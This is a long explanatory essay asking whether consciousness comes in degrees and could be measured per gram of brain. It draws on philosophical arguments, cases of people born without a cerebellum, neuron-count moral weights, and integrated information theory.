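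Someone having a vivid dream may be seeing faces and landscapes and feeling terrified, but can't respond to the room or notice that the story makes no sense. A lightly sedated person who can answer simple questions may be experiencing little more than a blur. The dreamer would then be more conscious than the sedated person in one respect and less in another. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen therefore want to replace levels of consciousness with several dimensions. Some concern what a person can be conscious of, and others concern what the person can do with it, such as reason about it or use it to control an action.

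In Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, Hohwy says that a person is either conscious or not, and after that "it's a matter of how much you're conscious of" and what you do with it. He thinks it would be more useful to ask whether a patient with a brain injury can hear their family's voices or only meaningless noise than to ask how conscious the patient is.

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) take the same approach to whether some animals are more conscious than others. They propose giving each species a profile instead of a rank, based on five dimensions: how much detail an animal perceives, how finely it feels things as good or bad, how unified its experience is at any moment, how well it connects experiences over time, and how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world. An octopus might score high on perceptual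 detail but lower on unity, because so much of its nervous system is in its arms.

Nobody has settled how many dimensions there are or how to choose them. Those that concern what a person can do with an experience seem to measure something other than the experience itself. A completely paralysed person can do much less with a pain than someone who can reach for a painkiller, but the pain may be just as bad.

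Something with many dimensions can still have a single amount. A box has a length, a width and a height, yet its volume is one number. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Lee similarly distinguishes a thing with many dimensions from a property with many dimensions. Geometry provides the rule for boxes, which is to multiply the three lengths. For experience, we would need a rule for how much unity makes up for a given loss of detail, and nobody has a good reason to prefer one rule to another.

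Without such a rule, we can still say that one creature is more conscious than another if it is ahead on every dimension. But this will settle few cases if there are many dimensions. Suppose a separate coin toss decided which of two animals was ahead on each dimension. With five dimensions, one animal would be ahead on all of them in one pair out of 16. With 20, this would happen in about one pair out of half a million.

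### Whether there are degrees above zero

Some philosophers think that experience itself has no degrees, even if much that goes with it does. William Lycan, in IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, distinguishes three kinds of consciousness. Perceptual consciousness is awareness of one's surroundings, and an animal that takes in more information or has more senses has more of it. State consciousness is awareness of one's own mental states, which can be dim or vivid depending on how much attention one pays to them. Lycan accepts degrees for both, but not for phenomenal consciousness. He says that if someone is at all aware of their own mental state, there is something it is like to be in it.

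Conscious Entities' *degrees of consciousness* (2019) points out that experience could still come in degrees even though Lycan has shown that a creature has either some or none. By his reasoning, wealth would have no degrees either, because anyone who owns anything has some.

Peter Carruthers argues similarly in *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* on The Brains Blog. He accepts that a patient can be barely awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but insists that being barely awake is still definitely like something. He infers that it makes no sense to talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness. The patient's case shows that a faint experience is fully an experience, but this doesn't rule out degrees, since a faint light is also fully a light and is still fainter than a bright one.

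Part of the trouble is that several questions sound alike. Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, separates them with the example of a dimmer switch. A lamp with a dimmer has degrees of brightness, whereas an ordinary switch has only on and off. If there is a dimmer, it may turn smoothly or have exactly ten settings, so having degrees is different from being continuous. Both are different from having vague boundaries, which the words "tall" and "scientist" both have, although one person can be taller than another and nobody can be "more scientist". (Whether there are creatures that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly not is a question about vague boundaries.)

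In 2020 Lee advised people to avoid the phrase "degrees of sentience". He thought many features of experience come in degrees, including its intensity, duration, complexity and precision, but he wasn't sure that any of them was a quantity of experience, as brightness is a quantity of light. He has since become more favourable to the idea, and argues in the 2023 paper that the main objections to it fail.

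Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that "conscious" sometimes works as what linguists call a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "bent". A rod with any bend at all is bent, yet one rod can be more bent than another. "Tall" is different, because a person with some height isn't automatically tall. If "conscious" works like "bent", then Lycan and Carruthers are right that any experience at all makes a creature conscious, but wrong to conclude that consciousness has no degrees.

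It is still odd to say that there is "more something it is like" to be a person than an ant, and Lee and Mankowitz discuss why such phrases sound wrong. But the grammar of a word can't show that the world contains anything for it to describe. There would have to be a graded property, call it D, that stands to being conscious as curvature stands to being bent:

- a creature is conscious if and only if its degree of D is above zero
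- one creature is more conscious than another if and only if its degree of D is higher

Many obvious candidates fail. Loudness is zero for someone enjoying a painting in silence, and wakefulness is low in someone having a vivid dream. A property could pass the first test by coincidence. Suppose that all conscious creatures, and no others, had a certain hormone in their blood. A creature with twice as much of the hormone would not necessarily be more conscious, because being conscious doesn't consist in having the hormone. For D to measure degrees of consciousness, being conscious has to consist in having some D.

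Theories of consciousness disagree about what being conscious consists in. Lee therefore concludes that whether it comes in degrees depends on which theory is true, though he argues that most theories imply that it does. If being conscious consists in having some integrated information, for instance, it comes in degrees because a system can have more or less of that information. If it consists in being aware of one's own mental states, it comes in degrees as long as that awareness does, which Lycan himself accepts. But if it consisted in a brain circuit being switched on, and the circuit could only be on or off, Lycan would be right that consciousness does not come in degrees.

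### What "twice as conscious" would require

Suppose one of the theories with degrees is true, so that a creature with no D has no experience and more D means more consciousness. This would give us a zero and an order, but not yet ratios. The square root of D has the same zero and puts creatures in the same order, but a creature with four times as much D as another has only twice the square root. Whether people are twice as conscious as dogs would therefore depend on which scale we used.

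Even if a theory gave a formula for calculating definite numbers, its supporters would still have to explain why those numbers, rather than their square roots, measure the amount of experience. For mass, weighing settles this, because two identical bricks together balance four half-bricks. Nobody has found a comparable test for experience, and the dispute between Fechner's law and the sone scale shows how hard it is to find one even for a single sense.

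It makes sense, then, to say that a toothache is getting worse, or that a sighted person's experience is richer in colour than a blind person's. It may even make sense to say that one creature is more conscious than another. But a ranking isn't enough to calculate consciousness per gram. If one animal has a one-gram brain and a D of 1, and another has a two-gram brain and a D of 3, the second has more D per gram, 1.5 against 1. The square root of D ranks the two animals in the same order, but it gives the second only about 0.87 per gram and the first still 1, so the first now has more consciousness per gram.

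## Whether more brain means more experience

Even if experience comes in amounts, to have an amount per gram it would also have to add up over the parts of a brain, as the mass of a heap of sand adds up over its grains. Someone missing a tenth of their brain would then be missing roughly a tenth of their experience, and someone missing most of their neurons might be missing most of it. Some people are missing both a tenth of their brain and most of their neurons.

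### People without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the head beneath the rest of the brain, helps to coordinate movement. According to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, it holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but weighs only about 150 grams, a tenth of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex and the wiring beneath it make up 82% of that mass, or roughly 1.2 kilograms, according to the BioNumbers entry *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, but hold only about 16 billion neurons. A gram of cerebellum therefore contains about 450 million neurons, and a gram of cortex and its wiring about 13 million.

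These numbers are uncertain. Textbooks used to say that the brain has 100 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name a source for that figure. She and her colleagues got 86 billion by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the cells in samples of it. Goriely argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that this figure isn't justified either and that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Lent defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Older estimates also put most of the brain's neurons in the cerebellum, with counts there ranging from 70 to 101 billion.

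A few people are born without a cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes an accountant who went to doctors at 55 because of back pain. Scans showed that she had no cerebellum. She had had poor balance all her life and had broken bones in falls, but her strength and sensation were normal. The other patient, a 70-year-old retired mechanic, had always had very slurred speech and walked unsteadily, but his sensation was also normal. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a married woman of 24 who had a daughter and had not walked unaided until she was seven.

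All of these people were affected. *Small but Mighty* warns against the "neuromyth" that people can lack a cerebellum and still move and think normally, since every well-studied case has involved problems with both. One possible exception is H.C., a man who died in 1939 at the age of 76 and was found to have no cerebellum only when anatomists dissected his body. An earlier paper called the stories about his good motor skills bogus, but Boyd disputes this in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*. Many patients diagnosed as having no cerebellum turn out to have small remnants of one, according to *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*.

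But the accountant told her doctors that her back hurt, and there is no reason to doubt her. A person can evidently have experiences with about 17 billion neurons instead of the usual 86 billion. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* reports that researchers generally think the cerebellum plays little or no role in consciousness.

If the accountant has as much experience as other people, she has about five times as much per neuron and 11% more per gram. If experience per neuron were the same for everyone, most people would have about five times as much experience as she does, and nothing in her case suggests that they do.

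This doesn't prove that a normal cerebellum adds nothing. A town with two power stations may keep its lights on after losing one, even though both were supplying it. A brain that grows without a cerebellum may also organise itself differently. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man with almost no cerebellum, whose severe early difficulties with movement, thinking and emotion eased over the years. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* found that activity in the cerebellum varies somewhat with how conscious people are.

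The cases do make it very unlikely that every neuron contributes the same amount wherever it is. Giving a per-gram figure only for the cortex may not avoid this problem. People leave out the cerebellum because of how its neurons are connected, and connections matter within the cortex too. A gram of walnut has the same calories whether or not it is in a fruit cake, but nobody expects a gram of cortex in a dish to have its share of a person's experience.

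### Two brains in the same state

Even if experience doesn't add up across the parts of one brain, it might add up across brains. Two people with toothache seem to have twice as much pain between them as one. This is less obvious if their brains are identical down to the last atom and go through the same states.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that if a conscious brain were copied exactly, there would be two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. On the opposite view, Unification, there would be a single experience with two brains underlying it. Copying a brain in agony would then add no pain to the world, which Bostrom finds hard to accept.

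He strengthens the point by supposing that the universe is infinite, as it may well be. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we do. If duplicating a brain state added no experience, nobody could cause any pain, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere.

Unification would also undermine scientific measurement. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at 2.7 kelvins. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments would get 3.1. We can still trust our reading of 2.7 because far more observers get the correct result. But under Unification each possible experience occurs only once, so readings of 3.1 would be as common as readings of 2.7.

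Bostrom could find only one defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps a small piece of one for the matching piece of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed places. If you were the brain on the left, there was no moment when you moved to the right, yet your matter has ended up there. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are. At every moment of the operation there are two working brains, and each can have its own experience.

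Bostrom's moral argument shows that Unification would be unwelcome, not that it is false. He also says that under Unification your brain might stop producing experience tonight because it had entered a state that some other brain was in long ago. A defender could answer that your brain would instead share in an experience that already exists, as a new copy of a novel contains the same story as the old one. But a pain seems more like a performance than a story, and two orchestras playing the same symphony give two performances.

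If Bostrom is right, experience passes the doubling test, because two identical brains have twice as much of it as one. That would give an amount per brain, but not yet an amount per gram. Similarly, two identical towns have twice as many votes as one, but the number of votes doesn't depend on how much the voters weigh.

### How one computer becomes two

Bostrom then asks when the second experience begins. To make this easier to picture, he assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines one made of copper wires. The computer becomes two in these steps:

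1. Current flows along each wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the middle of each wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the wires along that plane.
4. We pull the two halves apart.

The procedure starts with one computer and ends with two, each running the whole program. Imagining a dividing plane can't have changed anything, and pulling apart two halves that are already insulated shouldn't matter either. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Before then, if the upper half of a wire had been blocked, current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half would keep running whatever happened to the other.

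Sliding in the insulation adds no copper and changes none of the currents, but on Bostrom's view it doubles the amount of experience. This is awkward for anyone who wants to assign an amount of experience per gram.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, considers the opposite conclusion in his essay on Reducing Suffering. Slipping some plastic into a wire may seem too trivial to double anyone's pain. If the pain doesn't double, each half must have half as much experience as the original, so experience would be proportional to the amount of wire. Tomasik mentions another writer, Almond, who accepts something like this and gives more moral value to a mind that runs on thicker wires. Tomasik leans towards Bostrom's view, because thickening a wire doesn't change what the computer calculates and it would be strange if it made a headache count for more.

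We can also add the insulation gradually, a few components at a time. More and more of the program then runs twice, so more and more of the experience exists in duplicate. For instance, the visual part might exist twice while the rest exists once.

If the insulation is everywhere but leaks at random, the two halves are partly independent throughout, and we can't single out one part of the experience as the part that exists twice. Bostrom thinks there might then be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

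Bostrom argues that a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same problem. Suppose each component has a 99% chance of performing an operation correctly. A run of 1,000 operations then has about one chance in 23,000 of containing no errors, and in such a run the computer goes through the same states as a reliable one. Now suppose the components become less and less reliable until their outputs are pure noise, which matches the reliable computer only by coincidence, and consider only the runs that do match. Bostrom finds it implausible that all the experience vanishes at some precise degree of unreliability, so he concludes that its quantity shrinks smoothly, passing through fractional values such as 0.85.

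A pain whose quantity drops from 1 to 0.3 in this way doesn't feel milder. Bostrom says there is less of it in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a certain headache than when two people do. This quantity is separate from the intensity and richness that people usually mean by degrees of consciousness.

The argument depends on the claim that experience can't stop suddenly when its physical basis changes gradually. But it could sometimes be indeterminate whether a program is running, as it is sometimes indeterminate whether a man is bald, and this wouldn't imply that there are fractions of an experience. Bostrom allows for this and suggests using fractions anyway, as a more precise way of speaking. The fractions would then be partly our choice, and they would still depend on how reliable and well insulated the components are, not on their mass.

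### Creatures that split down their thickness

In *Where Physics Meets Experience*, a 2008 story, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined creatures called Ebborians with brains as flat as paper. Electricity flows across the sheet in the same pattern through its whole thickness. An Ebborian reproduces by splitting its brain into two thinner sheets, which both keep thinking and grow thicker until they can split again. The characters have an almost complete theory of physics, but they can't agree on when one Ebborian becomes two.

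If there were an amount of experience per gram, thickness would affect how much experience an Ebborian had. One about to split would have twice as much as each of its offspring, though everything would feel the same to all three.

Counting sheets and ignoring thickness also has a strange consequence. Suppose an Ebborian buys a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. It arranges to be put to sleep and split into a million thin copies if it wins. The copies wake up, learn that they won, and are later fused back together. If expectations should follow the number of copies, the Ebborian has about a 50% chance of waking up a winner. If they should follow thickness, each copy counts for a millionth as much, and the chance stays at one in a million.

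The lottery gives a real reason to count by thickness, though one of Yudkowsky's characters notices the problem and isn't sure that the strange conclusion is wrong. One could also block the trick by denying that expectations should follow the number of copies at all, as another character does. That would leave open how much experience a thick sheet contains.

The layers of an Ebborian's brain all do the same thing, whereas the parts of a human brain mostly do different things. So even if a thicker Ebborian had more experience, it wouldn't follow that a person has more experience than a mouse.

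### Split brains

The nearest human counterpart is an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the best-known experiments on these patients, researchers briefly show a word to the left of where the patient is looking, so only the right half of the brain receives it. The left half usually controls speech, and the patient says he saw nothing. Yet his left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out the object the word names.

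*The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* mentions such findings as evidence that some contents of consciousness can be confined to one half of the brain. The findings don't establish that the patient has become two people. Outside the laboratory, the patients mostly behave like one person, and the two halves still share a body and some connections deeper in the brain. Bostrom points out that split-brain patients are not examples of duplication, since we suspect two minds only because the halves seem to have different experiences.

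Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one half of the brain. Many of these children go on to talk, learn and play, which suggests that one half can be enough for a mind. If experience simply added up, two connected halves should make two minds, or one mind with twice as much experience. But in most people they seem to make one mind, and nobody has shown that children with one working half have half as much experience. The children's own reports can't rule this out, because a child could hardly notice a deficit of the kind Bostrom describes.

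### Counting neurons to compare animals

People who want to reduce suffering often have to choose which animals to help, so they try to estimate moral weights, which express how much one animal's welfare counts compared with another's. Some base these weights on neuron counts. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by this measure the same degree of suffering would count about 390 times as much in a human as in a chicken.

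Adam Shriver examined this method for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It is appealing because scientists can count neurons in almost any species. Brain size is a poor substitute for a neuron count because neurons vary in size. Birds, for example, tend to have small neurons because they have to stay light. Herculano-Houzel compares the capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain, to the capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs 52 grams but contains more neurons. The monkey is also far more resourceful.

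But neuron counts don't tell us how much a brain can do either, because that also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how far and how fast signals travel, and how soon a neuron can fire again. Bees have about a million neurons, yet bumblebees can recognise by touch an object they have only seen, and they seem to play. Even if neuron counts did predict intelligence, it would be unclear why a clever animal's pain should matter more. Small children do badly on intelligence tests, and we don't discount their pain for that reason. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since someone who understands that a pain will soon be over may suffer less from it.

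The most relevant question is whether more neurons mean more pain or pleasure. One study found that people who were more sensitive to pain had a thicker cortex in one brain region, but other studies found more pain in people with less brain volume in areas linked to pain. Hundreds of brain-imaging experiments have not produced a reliable measure of pain. The best predictor of pain is the pattern of brain activity, not the number of active neurons. Rethink Priorities concludes that neuron counts should be only one consideration among several.

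These findings come mostly from comparisons between people, whose brains are much alike, so they are little evidence of how a person's experience differs from a bee's. They also concern the intensity of pain, and can't show whether a larger brain has a greater quantity of pain in Bostrom's sense, because a difference in quantity wouldn't affect what anyone reports.

### Many minds in one brain

Neuron counts might also matter because some parts of a human brain have more neurons than an entire insect. If insects are conscious, such a part might be conscious on its own, and might still be conscious within a larger brain. A human brain would then contain many minds besides the one that talks.

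If there were one such mind for every 220 million neurons, a chicken would have one and a human about 390. Someone who gave this idea a 4% chance, and otherwise assumed one mind per animal, would still expect a human to have about 17 times as many minds as a chicken.

Rethink Priorities assessed this hypothesis of "conscious subsystems" separately and thought it very unlikely. Functionalists, for example, count a state as pain only if it has the right causes and effects, and a clump of neurons in the visual system doesn't detect injuries or pull limbs away from them. If humans have conscious subsystems, other animals probably have them too. With one for every 10,000 neurons, a human would have 8.6 million and a chicken 22,000, so the human would still have about 390 times as many.

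Tomasik adds that the parts of a brain needn't suffer when the whole animal does. When a rat hurts its foot, many of its neural circuits go on passing signals as before. He imagines a person whose brain consists of a million insect-sized parts, 100,000 of which are in distress at any ordinary moment. A punch in the face raises the number to 200,000, so it adds distress in only 100,000 of the million parts. Tomasik made these numbers up, but they show how the harm from an injury could grow more slowly than the size of the brain.

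If the brain had conscious subsystems, the amount of experience could grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, as an amount per gram requires. But no one would have all of that experience. The accountant's back pain would be one experience among millions in her head, and she would know nothing about the rest.

The idea also implies a huge number of minds in one brain if minds can overlap. A person who lost a small piece of cortex would still be conscious, whichever piece it was. So perhaps the rest of the brain is already a conscious mind, whichever piece we leave out. A brain with 100 parts that could lose any three and stay conscious would contain 161,700 such minds. A brain with 1,000 parts that could lose any 30 would contain more than 10⁵⁷. It seems much more sensible to treat these as different descriptions of one mind.

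### Ten small brains and one large one

Moral weights proportional to brain size imply that ten animals with 100-gram brains have as much experience in total as one animal with a 1-kilogram brain. Some people find this absurd because, they argue, experience comes from organising matter into large, complex structures, so a kilogram of brain in one animal should have far more experience than the same kilogram divided among ten.

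Others think the single large brain should count for less than the ten small ones. Tomasik compares a man exercising to music with a snail that gets an electric shock. Both receive 50 pain signals. The man also receives 500 pleasant signals and barely notices his sore knee, whereas the snail receives only five pleasant signals and recoils. If what matters is how bad things are from the animal's own point of view, a small brain could suffer as much as a large one. Tomasik is undecided and regards the choice as a moral judgement rather than a discovery. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists related questions as open, including whether a pain's duration should be measured by the clock or by how long it feels.

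The table compares several rules, giving each 100-gram brain 100 units of experience. The power of 5/6 comes from Tomasik's example of the punch.

| How experience grows with brain mass | Ten 100 g brains | One 1 kg brain | Units per gram in the 1 kg brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| As the power of 5/6 | 1,000 | 681 | 0.68 |
| In proportion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| As the power of 3/2 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 3.2 |
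| As the square | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The amount of experience per gram is constant only if experience grows in proportion to brain mass. Under any other rule, the amount per gram depends on the size of the whole brain, just as a planet's gravitational binding energy per gram depends on the size of the planet.

A square rule would make sense if experience depended on pairs of neurons and every neuron interacted with every other, since ten times as many neurons form about 100 times as many pairs. But a neuron connects directly to only a tiny fraction of the others, much as a water molecule noticeably attracts only its near neighbours. If the number of connections per neuron stays about the same, the total grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Long chains of connections might still matter, but we would need a theory of experience to say how much.

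People who think experience grows more than in proportion to brain size also have to choose how to measure size. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's and has 257 billion neurons, of which 251 billion are in the cerebellum. That leaves about 6 billion elsewhere, compared with about 17 billion in a human. An elephant would have about nine times as much experience as a person if experience grew as the square of brain mass, but about an eighth as much if it grew as the square of the number of neurons outside the cerebellum.

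## Two physical measures of consciousness

The rules in the table above are guesses that a theory of consciousness with a formula could replace. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed one, integrated information theory (IIT), in 2004. It gives a physical system a number, Φ (phi), which Tononi takes to be the system's amount of consciousness. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark suggested that we might recognise conscious matter by a few measurable properties, as we recognise a liquid by its viscosity and compressibility.

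### Finding the weakest cut

Φ measures how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. To calculate it, one imagines cutting the system in two, works out how much influence the cut would sever, and repeats this for every possible cut. Φ is the amount of influence severed by the cut that severs the least.

Tononi and his colleagues have revised the formula several times. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a version of an early one that is simple enough to work out by hand. It applies to a system of units that are either on or off and all update at the same moment. We divide the units into groups A and B, set every unit in A at random, leave B as it is, and let the system take one step. A's influence on B is the amount of randomness in B after that step, measured in bits (a fair coin toss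 has one bit). We then measure B's influence on A in the same way and add the two numbers.

Suppose two binary units each copy the other's state. Setting the first at random makes the second random one step later, so the first's effect on the second is 1 bit. The second's effect on the first is also 1 bit. Two units can be divided in only one way, so Φ is the sum of these effects, 2 bits. If each unit copied itself instead, neither would affect the other and Φ would be 0.

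If two of the copying pairs sit side by side with no connection between them, the four units together have a Φ of 0, because a cut between the pairs severs nothing. Φ is therefore neither an extensive quantity, which would have doubled to 4 bits, nor an intensive one, which would have stayed at 2 bits.

We next connect the two pairs, units 1 and 2 and units 3 and 4. Each unit still reads its partner but now also reads one unit from the other pair, and it turns on if exactly one of the two units it reads is on. Unit 1 reads unit 3, unit 2 reads unit 4, and units 3 and 4 both read unit 2. If we set units 3 and 4 at random, 2 bits reach the first pair. If we set units 1 and 2 at random, only 1 bit reaches the second pair, because both of its units depend on unit 2 and neither depends on unit 1. Cutting the connections between the pairs therefore loses 3 bits.

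Cutting off a single unit severs only 2 bits. But a single unit can never have much influence, so Tononi divided the bits each cut severs by the number of units in the smaller part before comparing cuts. The cut between the pairs then scores 1.5, and cutting off one unit scores 2. No other cut scores below 1.5, so Φ is the 3 bits severed by the cut between the pairs.

### Only the winner is conscious

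Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with properties that they think every possible experience has, and turn each one into a requirement for physical systems. One of these properties is that an experience has definite borders. For example, someone waking up in bed experiences the wall in front of them but not the wall behind their head. The corresponding physical requirement, called exclusion, is that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious.

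Version 4.0 uses two numbers where the early version used one. The first, φₛ, is used to identify the winning system. The second, Φ, measures how much consciousness that system has, and is the sum of contributions from the system's parts and from the ways those parts overlap.

Before we connected the four units, exclusion left two winners with 2 bits each. Now the whole has 3 bits and no smaller group of its units can have more than 2, so the whole is the only winner. If such simple things had experiences, connecting the units would have turned two minds with 4 bits between them into one mind with 3, without adding or removing a unit.

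Two people in separate rooms are like the unconnected pairs. A cut between their brains severs no connections, so the two brains taken as one system have zero Φ. The two people therefore have no joint mind, and each keeps their own. This agrees with Bostrom's view that two identical brains have two experiences. But they have twice the amount of consciousness only if we choose to add the amounts in separate minds.

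Conversation links two brains far more weakly than the parts of each brain are linked. Under IIT, if the link became strong enough, the pair could become conscious in place of the two individuals. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* imagines the members of a workshop communicating so obsessively that the group becomes conscious and they turn into unconscious "zombies". In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports IIT, accepts this and holds that a crowd could have a mind only if everyone in it lost their own.

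Koch also thinks that a handful of neurons in a dish may have a tiny amount of experience. The same neurons in a working brain would have none of their own, because they would belong to a larger conscious system. This rules out the conscious subsystems that Rethink Priorities considered. It also means that we can't find out how much experience a gram of cortex has by examining that gram alone, because the amount depends on what the gram is connected to. According to Koch, when someone falls into deep sleep, the large system in the cortex breaks up into many tiny ones, though the brain's weight stays the same.

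The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that exclusion conflicts with another of IIT's starting points, that an experience exists for itself. If someone wired your brain into a much more integrated machine, your experience could end because of something outside your head. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, reply that existing for itself means only that an experience doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view. This removes the contradiction, but it is still strange that a mind could vanish while its brain went on working almost as before.

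### Grids, rings and DVD players

Aaronson asked what kinds of system have a large Φ. A long row of logic gates, where each gate affects only its neighbours, can always be split by cutting a few connections, so Φ stays about the same however long the row is. Halving a square grid requires cutting a whole line of connections, so Φ grows as the square root of the number of gates. Φ grows fastest in expanders, which are networks in which every large group of units has many connections to the rest. The table shows how Φ changes when the number of units increases a hundredfold.

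| Network | Φ is multiplied by | Φ per unit is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Row | about 1 | 0.01 |
| Square grid | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expander | 100 | 1 |

Even for expanders Φ isn't extensive, because two unconnected expanders together have a Φ of zero.

Aaronson objects that under IIT, very dull systems can have an enormous Φ. One of his examples multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers, which is roughly what a DVD player does to correct errors caused by scratches. The table makes every large group of outputs depend on every large group of inputs, and Φ is half of all the information in the system. With about 10¹⁴ numbers in the list, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Aaronson concludes that integrated information can't be what makes something conscious.

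Tononi replied with an essay entitled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider". According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that even a plain square grid of gates is conscious. Someone looking at a blank wall is aware of countless positions and of how close together or far apart they are. Tononi thinks something physical has to account for this structure, and that a grid of units in the brain would do so whether the units were on or off. Aaronson answers that seeing a wall is different from being one. He adds that a rope also looks richly structured, with every point to the left or right of every other, yet on Tononi's theory a row of gates has almost no Φ.

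Tononi and Aaronson also disagree about how to test a theory of consciousness. Tononi says that science often overturns common sense. Aaronson compares IIT to a new kind of thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. Physicists could redefine temperature in terms of molecules only because the new definition still made boiling water hotter than ice, as everyone already agreed it was. In his view, a measure that rates a grid of logic gates as more conscious than a person fails the same kind of test.

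Tononi's best evidence is the cerebellum. Its modules have few connections with one another, so its Φ should be low despite its many neurons. That would explain why people born without a cerebellum seem to have ordinary experiences, which counts in IIT's favour. But as Aaronson notes, Tononi relies here on the general agreement that the cerebellum is not conscious, while dismissing the equally general agreement that grids are not. For all anyone knows, the cerebellum has an experience of its own that the rest of the brain can't report.

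In version 4.0, gates don't need to form a grid. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studied a ring in which each gate reads itself and its next two neighbours, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on. He proved that the whole ring is more integrated than any of its parts if it has at least eight gates and their number isn't a multiple of three. Once every gate is on, nothing in the ring ever changes, but in that state a ring of 20 gates has a Φ of more than 26 million, and a ring of 40 has one of more than 10⁴⁶.

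Φ is so large because it now includes a contribution from every group of overlapping parts, and each additional part doubles the number of groups. Even a planet's binding energy grows far more slowly, because it includes contributions only from pairs. One ring of 40 gates has vastly more Φ than two rings of 20, so Φ per gate depends mainly on the number of gates in the ring.

### What a large Φ would be an amount of

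Barrett and colleagues think people misread such results by equating a high Φ with a lot of consciousness. They argue that an inactive grid, however large, would have a very thin, unchanging experience of empty space, with no sense of time. They suggest describing a creature's consciousness with several numbers, such as its average Φ over a period, how much its experience varies, and how complex the experience is. They doubt that IIT could cover everything that matters, including the capacity to suffer.

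This makes the conscious grid easier to accept, but it leaves Φ without a clear meaning. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, considers a grid with ten times the Φ of your brain, which according to IIT has ten times as much consciousness as you. Supporters of IIT presumably don't mean that the grid has ten times as many experiences, or that it hears sounds ten times as loud. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* also objects that the meaning of Φ is unclear, and Barrett and colleagues concede that it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures. If so, we could divide Φ by mass to get a number of units per gram, but we wouldn't know what the units measured.

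### Networks on the edge of order

Φ takes too much computation to calculate for networks anywhere near the size of a brain. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, avoided this problem by using a simplified measure related to Φ and a model from the physics of magnets. The model has infinitely many units, each of which can point up or down and slightly influences all the others. When the influence is weak, about half the units point each way. Above a critical strength, which they set at 1, most of the units point the same way.

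Even though the network is infinite, its integration is finite at almost every strength and grows without limit only as the strength falls towards 1. Their formula gives an integration of about 4 at a strength of 1.01 and about 43 at 1.0001. Near this critical point, a small disturbance spreads through the entire network, so even the least damaging cut makes a large difference.

The amount of integration in this model therefore depends on how close the connection strength is to the critical point. Away from that point, the total is finite even with infinitely many units, so the amount per unit is zero. Near it, changing the strength by 1% multiplies the total by ten without adding any units.

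Aguilera and Di Paolo also split a network into an "agent" and its "environment". When they were fairly weakly connected, the agent alone was the most integrated system near the critical point. With stronger connections, the agent and environment together were more integrated than the agent alone, so by IIT's rule the agent would no longer count as a separate mind.

They had to change the theory's measure to get these results. They looked only at a system's effects, not its causes, and they let the units outside the system behave normally instead of replacing them with random noise, because the noise produced infinite values in the wrong places. The results are good evidence about integration in general, but they don't give the value of Φ itself.

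### Whether Φ has a value for a brain

All these networks consist of simple units that update in step. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that most real systems don't have a definite Φ, for three reasons.

The first concerns how to measure the damage done by a cut. This requires comparing the probabilities of what the system would do with and without the cut, and there are many ways to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) lists the choices involved in defining a measure like Φ, which give 420 possible combinations. Only a handful of these had the basic properties he thought such a measure should have.

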